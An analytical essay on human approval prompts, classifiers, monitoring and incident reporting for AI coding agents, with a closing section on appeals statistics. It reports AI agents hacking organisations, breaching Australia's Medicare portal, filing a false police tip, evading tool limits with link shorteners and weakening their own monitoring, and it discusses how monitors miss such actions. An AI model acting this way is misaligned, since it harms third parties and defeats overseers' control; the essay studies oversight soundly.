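Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click through without reading. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. As with overridden medication alerts, whether a high rate shows inattention depends on how many of the requests deserved approval.

Judging by OpenAI's figures, most requests deserve approval. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, of which 720 would have prompted the user in manual mode. An automated reviewer approved 713 of these and denied seven. If the reviewer was roughly right, a person who approved all 720 without reading them would have been correct about 99% of the time, but would have let through the seven that the reviewer denied.

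Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of plans. In Claude Code, a plan is a proposal for how to do a whole task, and a user who rejects it can keep planning and tell the agent what to change. A developer may therefore reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design. Still, the gap suggests that people engage more with a proposal they can discuss than with a single command. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on one line.

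Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic suggests that experienced users switch from approving every step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary.

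That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Most interruptions also don't seem to concern danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting is also a poor substitute for an approval prompt when a harmful action, such as deleting a database, takes only a second.

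### The experiment with 1,053 testers

These figures don't measure what share of dangerous actions people stop. To estimate that share, Anthropic used planted errors, which are known errors inserted into the work to test whether a check catches them. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew only that they were being evaluated in a coding study, not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and approving it did no harm.

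The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Every planted command produced a prompt, so the trigger rate was 100% if the prompt counts as the start of the check. The correction rate was 13.6%. Coverage is lower in ordinary use. If a quarter of sessions bypassed prompts and dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions, people would stop about 10% of dangerous commands (0.75 × 13.6%). Rules that allow whole classes of commands would reduce this share further.

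Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Ordinary Claude Code users reject 3% of all prompts. The groups differ, but the closeness of the last two rates suggests that after 50 or more prompts, the danger of a command made little difference to how people responded.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline compares different people and may not be due to tiredness or habit, the obvious explanation. Testers who had already gone through 50 prompts may have been approving them quickly from the start. Randomizing the position of the planted command would have helped to rule this out, but Anthropic does not say whether it did so.

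### What a person adds to the classifier

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. The classifier and the testers therefore both stopped 137 commands (937 − 800) and both missed 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
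| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The researchers planted every command, so they know that 110 got past both checks. Otherwise, they would have had to estimate that number with a statistical method such as capture-recapture.

Testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5.2% (95% interval roughly 2% to 11%), compared with 14.6% of the commands that it blocked. If the two checks had failed independently, testers would have stopped 13.6% of the missed commands, or about 16. Adding a human reviewer would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, rather than to the 90.5% predicted by independence. Multiplying the two miss rates in a safety case would give nearly three times the actual benefit of adding the reviewer.

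The two checks probably overlapped because some commands appeared harmless under both. Session length can't explain the overlap, since the classifier's block rate stayed flat as sessions got longer.

Human approval might add more when people are working on their own projects than it did with the testers. Anthropic examined the classifier's mistakes on real actions and found that in most cases the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a developer who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. The developer knows what they meant by the request, but a tester working on an assigned task has much less information for judging what was agreed to.

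### How far the results apply

Anthropic sells Claude Code, including its ability to run long autonomous sessions, and published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default. This commercial interest is a reason to want an independent replication, though the company did publish the numbers showing how little the two checks complemented each other.

The testers also had little reason to be careful, because the code was not theirs and a destructive command would only have affected a temporary environment. Developers with valuable files on their computers may be more attentive. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also describes the planted commands as clearly dangerous, while real mistakes can be subtler.

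The classifier may do less well on subtler cases too. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. These came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so employees had evidently stopped some of them. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

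Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Auto mode's percentage would also be lower if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in that mode, even if it were no safer.

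### Independent experiments on human review

Other researchers have found that people stop far more than 13.6% of bad requests when such requests are common.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned task. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each, half of them unsafe.

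| Reviewers and what they saw | Bad requests | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers in the coding study, ordinary prompts | One per session | 13.6% |
| People supervising a simulated day, every action described in plain language | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Volunteers, short description of the action | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Volunteers, description plus a full log of earlier steps | 6 of 12 | 67.5% |
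| Volunteers, action linked to the relevant earlier steps | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

In both independent experiments, participants had nothing to do but review requests, and each saw fewer than 20. A developer trying to finish a program may see only one dangerous request in hundreds, and so has much less reason to expect a problem. The higher figures probably reflect what people can do when they are paying attention.

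These figures also depend on what counts as a bad request. Yan's seven bad requests included phoning the airport to confirm a flight and posting publicly that the user was travelling. Among people who reviewed every action, 88% approved the call and 21% approved the post. Some participants may have welcomed help they had not asked for, so an approval was not necessarily a mistake.

Hossain and colleagues show that even an attentive reader can miss the danger in an approval prompt. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename is unremarkable, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file's contents came from.

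Most of the improvement in the experiment came from giving reviewers more information. Linking the action to the relevant steps seemed to help further, but the difference from the plain log could be due to chance. However, the median decision time rose from 16 seconds with the short description to 33 seconds with the linked history, and the share of harmless requests that people approved fell from 92% to 86%. If only one of 1,000 requests were unsafe, a developer who performed the same way with the linked history would spend about nine hours reviewing them, reject around 140 harmless requests, and still have a one in four chance of approving the unsafe one. People would presumably reject fewer harmless requests if they learned that unsafe ones were rare, but they would probably also catch fewer unsafe ones.

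Developers also review an agent's finished code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a silent defect, or code that visibly failed. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. In earlier interviews by the same researchers, one person said they did not look at much of an agent's work "unless it is not working". A crash or failed test thus prompts developers to look more closely, and they may never do so when an error causes neither.

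Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve some of its actions with little scrutiny. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Code review can miss some harms, such as a leaked password, because they leave no trace in the finished code.

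Warning developers about the risks may not help much. In the same survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of seven types of action less carefully than others did. These habits are self-reported, and the developers who know most about the risks may be more willing to admit to careless approval.

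### Showing people fewer requests

If people stop paying attention because they see too many prompts, a classifier could handle routine requests and leave only the doubtful ones to a person. Claude Code's auto mode partly works like this. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the session returns to manual approval. Cursor, another coding tool, has a similar system. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

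Yan's experiment is an early test of whether people judge requests better when they see fewer of them. In one group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions automatically and asked the participant about the other ten, which included all seven that went beyond the task. These seven made up 70% of the prompts in this group, compared with 39% in the group that reviewed all 18 actions. Participants who saw fewer requests still approved 46% of the actions that went beyond the task, slightly more than the 40% approved in the other group.

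The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and a session of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter. But people showed no sign of becoming more suspicious when most of the requests they saw were bad. They may have had no way to tell that the model had already removed the safe requests, or may have assumed that it had removed the dangerous ones.

Letting people set rules in advance did not solve the problem either. A third group chose whether the assistant could spend money, send messages, delete things or read private data always, never, or only after asking. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. This group stopped only about 40% of the bad requests. Of the 148 that went through, participants approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically. The weaker protection is therefore hard to blame on the rules themselves,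 though Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment.

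## Detecting and reporting incidents at AI developers

A permission prompt gives someone a chance to stop an agent before it acts. But AI developers also run their models in huge numbers of automated tests where nobody approves each step. If a model does something unintended, the developer may only find out afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that their models had misused real government websites. In two cases with well-documented dates, the authority responsible for the website learned of the misuse more than eleven weeks later.

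### From an unintended action to a public report

Developers usually keep a transcript of each session, which records what the model wrote and which tools it used. Handling an incident starts when a monitor, an employee or an outsider flags a session as a possible problem. A person then reviews the transcript to see whether the model did something wrong. If it did, the developer has to contain the damage, for example by stopping the test or cutting off the model's internet access. It also has to tell the people affected, who may need to make repairs of their own. Finally, it can publish an account so that other developers know what to look for.

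Transcripts give AI developers an advantage over hospitals, which often record a harm as an incident only after staff decide it is worth reporting. A transcript exists whether or not anyone thought the session mattered, so a developer can search old sessions for a new kind of error months later.

People affected by an incident don't have the transcripts and may not notice that anything happened. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests, using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, two of the organisations said they had not detected the activity, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. A developer that relied on complaints would probably have missed at least two of the three incidents.

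### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented witness account to a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's task was to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model wrote that it had seen "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page did not describe the perpetrator.

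Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it acknowledged that its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A monitor that only checked whether the model followed its instructions might therefore have found nothing wrong.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, while reviewing old test transcripts. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that this review began in July with cybersecurity tests and reached lower-risk tasks like this one last. Police say that Anthropic shut down the testing process the day it found the tip and added a validation step for future tests. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the company notified the police on 7 October. Anthropic says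 it did so "as soon as our technical review was complete", but the police called the overall delay "unacceptable".

No earlier check had raised an alarm at Anthropic, perhaps because its offline monitoring still left out most evaluations, as it had in April.

The police had not noticed the tip either, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Their system had marked the notification email as spam, so nobody reviewed the tip and it never reached the centre that vets such information. This limited the damage, but it also removed the best chance that someone in the department would question the tip. Officers found the tip in their records only after a meeting with Anthropic on 8 October.

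### The breach of the Australian Medicare portal

The Australian case began a month earlier. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from one government health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

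OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The failed attempt at the first agency could have been an earlier warning, but nothing in the published timeline suggests that it triggered an alert.

On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address where the public can report security problems. OpenAI wrote that one of its models had found a "security vulnerability" and used it to read program files and settings and create a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

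Services Australia staff found the email during a daily inbox check the next afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They started to validate the report on 14 September and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The agency's security centre operates around the clock, but in this timeline it starts working on the breach only after the email. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the incident until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

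*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government publicly disclosed the hack on 24 September. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late notice, and that three other government systems were potentially compromised. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious about the delay.

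### Where the time went

| | False tip, Philadelphia | Medicare portal, Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Model acts | 18 July | 19 June |
| Developer has found the incident | 28 September (day 72) | By 12 August (day 54) |
| Developer notifies the authority | 7 October (day 81) | 10 September (day 83) |
| Authority confirms it | 8 October (day 82) | 15 September (day 88) |
| Public learns of it | 9 October (day 83) | By 24 September (day 97) |

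Both authorities waited about twelve weeks for notice. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to report it, while OpenAI took at most 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 to report it. Faster detection would have helped most in Philadelphia. In Australia, OpenAI could have given notice a month earlier by writing to the authority as soon as it had documented the breach, and perhaps several days earlier still by contacting senior officials directly.

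In both cases, the developer found the incident by searching old transcripts. These searches are valuable, but they cannot stop an action in progress. If a model had done something more serious on either date, no one at the company would have known for weeks.

### How developers searched past activity

Anthropic's searches show that a review can easily miss relevant records. The review that found the three hacked organisations came after OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had used an AI agent to help find runs in which Claude might have had internet access, but the search missed a set of them.

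In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside reviewer, Anthropic noticed that it had overlooked some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these contained a fourth incident, from January, about seven months earlier.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

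Finding all four again is encouraging but a weak test of the search. A search with an independent 50% chance of detecting each such incident would still find all four about one time in 16. The four were also unusually alike, since all came from tests built by the same outside partner, in which a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet while it was told it was in a simulation. The search could find that kind of incident reliably and still miss others.

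The search also had a severity threshold. Anthropic reported "no other cases of similar or worse severity", which didn't rule out less severe ones. Nineteen days after publishing that result, Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip, which it considers much less severe than the hacking.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several such cases in four groups: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around restrictions on data, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. The company notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

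The report does not give a simple total. In one test, Claude "several times" submitted forms it was only supposed to fill in. Novaknown relays reporting that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic was already reviewing old transcripts by August but had not yet reached those from its lower-risk tests.

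OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September, according to Fortune. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reports that the total had reached 19 by 16 October and that most of the cases dated from May or June. Much of the increase therefore reflects when OpenAI found or published the cases rather than a sudden rise in misbehaviour that autumn.

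### How much monitors and people read

Anthropic's monitors covered only part of its internal traffic in April, and researchers read about 50 records a week. At that pace, they would need about 3,500 years to read the 9.2 million transcripts from the September search, so they depend on software to pick out what to read.

Anthropic also corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) three days after publication. The company clarified that its red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat a safeguard, had covered one key component of the monitoring system rather than the whole system. A strong result for one component is weak evidence of whether an alarm gets through the later filters to a person.

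Mowshowitz notes that the August risk report includes a case of agents that had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions.

By the end of August, Anthropic had added a real-time classifier. Anthropic says the classifier checks for models that aggressively probe or escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly obtain internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This could have stopped the four hacking incidents but probably not the Philadelphia tip, because that test was supposed to use the internet.

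Bot Mutiny reports that in October, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". This sensible precaution suggests that Anthropic did not yet trust the monitoring to catch such actions.

### Why published cases give no trigger rate

A list of published incidents contains the cases that someone found, by any method, and that the company chose to disclose. It does not show how many unintended actions occurred in the sessions a monitor covered, or how many of those the monitor flagged.

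Suppose a developer's live monitor flags 20 incidents, and a later search of the same sessions finds another 20. The developer would publish the same 40 cases however many incidents the search missed, but the monitor's trigger rate depends on that number. If the search found all the incidents the monitor had missed, the rate was 50%. If it found half of them, there were 60 incidents in total and the rate was 33%. If it found a tenth, there were 220 and the rate was 9%.

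The known failures also don't establish how often Anthropic's monitoring notices a bad action in the traffic it reads. If the monitoring did not run on the tests in which the four hacking incidents occurred, those incidents show a lack of coverage and provide no evidence about the detection rate.

An agent could also reduce the trigger rate by interfering with its own monitoring. ABC News reported in October that OpenAI had disclosed two recent cases in which agents weakened their monitoring.

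In one published case, the total number of runs is known. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

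This gives an error rate of 21% (95% interval roughly 11% to 35%), compared with three incidents in the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed first. The two figures come from different models, tasks and definitions of an incident, but the gap shows how much the error rate can depend on the situation. Neither figure is a trigger rate, but someone could estimate one by running a monitor on the 43 AISI transcripts and counting how many of the nine bad runs it flagged. With so few bad runs, the true trigger rate could be as low as about 72% even if the monitor flagged all nine.

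Anthropic says its pre-release audits also did not reveal misalignment as severe as that seen in the hacking incidents. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured challenge that the model cannot solve within the rules.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. METR published its review of this assessment on 20 October. METR had some basis for comparison, since its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

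The reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, agreed as their best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026. But they thought this was mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of alignment training or safeguards such as monitoring. This is much less reassuring than the reason Anthropic emphasises. If models haven't caused a catastrophe mostly because they aren't capable enough, the absence of one is poor evidence that the monitors work, and the argument that the risk is low gets weaker as models become more capable.

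The reviewers called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. The same difficulty arises when a safety check is not triggered, because it may have missed a problem.

METR's reviewers had access to monitoring examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led them to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They did not test the monitors themselves, so they give no catch rate. Still, their judgement is a good reason to think that the published evidence makes the monitoring look somewhat better than it is.

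### Legal duties to report incidents

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents to a public authority. The laws identify these models partly by the number of calculations used to train them.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | RAISE Act | AI Act |
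| Reporting duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Broadly similar to California | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" |

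The bar for a reportable incident is high. California's law lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
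- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader in some respects. It includes death, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the type of incident. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

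The Philadelphia tip would almost certainly not have met California's threshold. The Medicare breach probably wouldn't have either, because nobody died or was injured and the damage appears to have been small. If the breach had happened in Europe, the code's category for cybersecurity breaches might have covered it, depending on how serious the authorities considered it. A developer could therefore comply with the California law without telling the state about most of the incidents that companies disclosed in 2026.

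Even with a lower threshold, much of the delay would have remained, because the deadlines start only when the developer discovers or identifies an incident. If California's 15-day limit had applied to both cases, Anthropic would have met it by taking nine days, while OpenAI would have missed it by taking 29 or more. The 72 days before Anthropic discovered its incident would not have counted. New York's 72-hour limit would be stricter, but a company could argue, as Anthropic did about the tip, that it had not finished determining what happened.

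These duties have not yet produced a useful public count. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports it receives, starting in January 2027, but the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. A low count in the first summary would be as ambiguous as any other low usage rate, and it could also reflect the high reporting threshold.

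Australia may set its own rules. Information Age reports that the Medicare breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the case for dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI took a month to write to Services Australia, and a duty to notify the owner of an affected system would address that delay. To shorten the weeks before that month, the law would also have to require developers to monitor their agents' activity or search it regularly.

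## What records of use can show about a check

The public records of most later checks, like California's planned summary of AI incident reports, count the cases that reached the check rather than the errors that occurred. How much anyone can infer about the cases that did not reach the check depends on how the recorded ones did.

### Which disputes reach a judgment

People don't appeal at random, so the overturn rate among appealed decisions may not match the error rate among all decisions. Legal scholars have studied a similar problem with lawsuits since 1984, when George Priest and Benjamin Klein published a model of which lawsuits settle and which go to trial. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) reviews the model and the later tests of it.

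In the model, each dispute has a position on a line that measures how far the defendant's conduct fell short of the legal standard. The plaintiff wins if the position is past a threshold. Neither side knows the exact position, so each estimates it with some random error and works out the plaintiff's chance of winning. They go to trial only if the plaintiff is sufficiently more optimistic than the defendant:

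*P*ₚ − *P*_d > (*C* − *S*)/*J*.

Here *P*ₚ and *P*_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff wins, *C* is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, *S* is their combined cost of settling, and *J* is the damages. If a trial costs $20,000 more than a settlement and the damages would be $100,000, the estimates must differ by more than 20 percentage points.

The two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning are most likely to differ widely when the case is near the threshold for liability. Suppose the defendant places the case one standard deviation further from liability than the plaintiff does. If the plaintiff places it exactly at the threshold, the two sides estimate the plaintiff's chance at 50% and 16%, so they go to trial. If the plaintiff places it two standard deviations short of the threshold, they estimate about 2% and 0.1%, so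 they settle. Trials therefore consist mostly of close cases. As both sides' estimates become more accurate, the plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches 50%, whether most of the original claims were strong or weak.

This result assumes that both sides have the same amount at stake, are equally well informed, and settle whenever a deal would benefit both. Priest and Klein did not prove it, but *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (Lee and Klerman, 2016) did, more than 30 years later. In many models where one side knows more than the other, the win rate does not tend towards 50%, and nearly all studies of real trials have found some other rate. Only 1% of American cases went to trial, so Priest and Klein inferred that 99% settled and expected real cases to be close to the model's limit. But judges decide many cases without a trial, and a better estimate of the settlement rate is about two-thirds.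 The model did better in *Toward a Taxonomy of Disputes* (Siegelman and Waldfogel, 1999), which tested its predictions of both trial rates and win rates and found that it fitted four of six types of case.

The evidence is much stronger for Priest and Klein's broader claim that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes. In one study, experts reviewed the files of medical malpractice claims. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the others. If half of all the claims had involved an error, only 30% of the claims that went to trial would have involved one.

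Selection can also work in the other direction. In the thirteenth century, judges began taking jury verdicts in private criminal prosecutions that the parties had already settled. Juries convicted 37% of defendants in settled cases, compared with 82% in cases that had not settled. An overturn rate can therefore be higher or lower than the error rate, and no standard correction will work for every check.

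Insurers and social media platforms seldom bargain with the people who appeal, so Priest and Klein's mechanism doesn't apply to them directly. TikTok's reversal rate of 46%, for example, isn't evidence that its appeals are mostly close cases. But other kinds of selection are likely. If an insurer reverses obvious mistakes after a phone call, the formal appeals that remain will be weaker on average. Patients who know a denial was correct, on the other hand, will tend not to appeal.

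Priest and Klein also thought that win rates could not be used to judge the quality of the underlying claims. The only direct test that Klerman and Lee know of contradicts this. The researchers expected employment discrimination suits to be weaker during recessions, because people who lose a job then have more trouble finding another and so have more reason to sue, even over weak claims. The plaintiffs' win rate did fall during recessions. A change in an overturn rate can therefore be informative, but only to someone who has a good idea of what else changed.

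### Naming, blaming and claiming

Priest and Klein's model starts with an existing dispute, but most errors never lead to one. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes three earlier steps. A person must recognise an injury (naming), hold someone else responsible for it (blaming) and ask that person or organisation for a remedy (claiming). Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Before they could seek compensation, they had to see this as a disease and then blame their employer or the manufacturer.

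When a check depends on complaints, its trigger rate is the product of the shares of people who complete each step. If half of those harmed recognise the harm, half of those blame someone and half of those make a claim, the trigger rate is 12.5%. The obstacles in earlier cases affect different steps. Job applicants who don't know that software rejected them can't recognise the harm. Patients who take a denial as an expert's judgement don't blame the insurer. Some Australians knew that their Robodebt was wrong but had no payslips to support a claim.

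Felstiner and colleagues argue that most people drop out at the early steps, which are the hardest to observe. For example, asking shipyard workers about their symptoms may cause some of them to notice an illness. Reforms usually target the last step, such as by waiving court fees, so they mainly help people who have already completed the others. Felstiner and colleagues suspect such reforms can even increase inequality. Similarly, a free appeal form would not help someone who doesn't suspect an error.

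The number of complaints can also change when the number of errors does not. A woman in Chicago described on television how she had won damages after police strip-searched her during a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women then phoned the station with similar stories. Their searches had already taken place, but the broadcast made them more willing to talk about them. Felstiner and colleagues also suggest that better-off consumers complain more about their purchases because they expect more, not because they buy worse goods. Two organisations with the same error rate could therefore receive very different numbers of appeals.

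Later research suggests the process is less orderly. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a review of 572 articles that use or cite this framework, emphasises the institutions people deal with and the audiences they discuss a problem with. This makes it harder to predict from the features of the appeals process alone how many errors will lead to a claim.

### Bounds on the error rate

Simple arithmetic limits the error rate even when nobody knows why people appeal. Let *a* be the usage rate, *o* the overturn rate and *u* the unknown error rate among decisions that nobody appealed. If every ruling on appeal is correct, the overall error rate is

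*e* = *a·o* + (1 − *a*)·*u*.

The records give *a* and *o*. Since *u* can be anything from 0 to 1, the error rate must satisfy

*a·o* ≤ *e* ≤ *a·o* + 1 − *a*.

The gap between the two bounds is 1 − *a*, the share of decisions that nobody appealed. For a rarely used check, the gap covers nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

| | Usage rate | Overturn rate | Possible error rate | If unappealed decisions are wrong no more often than appealed ones |
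|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov claim denials, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% to 99.8% | 0.1% to 34% |
| TikTok moderation in the EU, late 2025 | 6.0% | 46% | 2.8% to 96.8% | 2.8% to 46% |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% to 97.8% | 9.3% to 80.7% |

The HealthCare.gov records are therefore consistent with almost none or almost all of the denials being wrongful. (KFF gives the overturn rate as 34%, but its published counts give 37%. The rounded bounds are the same either way.) The share of wrongful denials that appeals catch is just as uncertain. Appeals corrected 0.1% of all denials, which could be all of the wrongful ones or about one in a thousand of them.

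Epidemiologists faced the same problem early in the covid-19 pandemic. By 6 April 2020, only about 0.5% of people in Illinois had been tested, so the results alone placed almost no limit on the infection rate. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) narrowed the range by assuming that untested people were infected no more often than tested people. After allowing for inaccurate tests, they concluded that between 0.1% and 51.7% of people in Illinois had been infected.

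The last column of the table makes the equivalent assumption about appeals. Under that assumption, the error rate (*e*) is at most the overturn rate (*o*), so the catch rate (*a·o*/*e*) is at least the usage rate (*a*). Appeals would then catch at least 0.3% of wrongful denials on HealthCare.gov and at least 11.5% in Medicare Advantage.

Manski and Molinari's assumption was reasonable because people usually needed symptoms or contact with an infected person to get a test. It is harder to justify for appeals. It would have been wrong for the malpractice claims, because those that went to trial were less likely to involve an error. It may also have been wrong for Robodebt, because the computer relied on averaging when people didn't respond, and those people were probably also less likely to appeal.

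Appeal rulings can also be wrong. Manski and Molinari allowed for 10% to 40% of negative test results being wrong. If 40% of the denials that HealthCare.gov insurers upheld on appeal were wrong, the upper limit in the last column would rise from 34% to 60%. The lower limit can be too high if insurers reverse correct denials after receiving new documents, which they apparently often do in Medicare Advantage.

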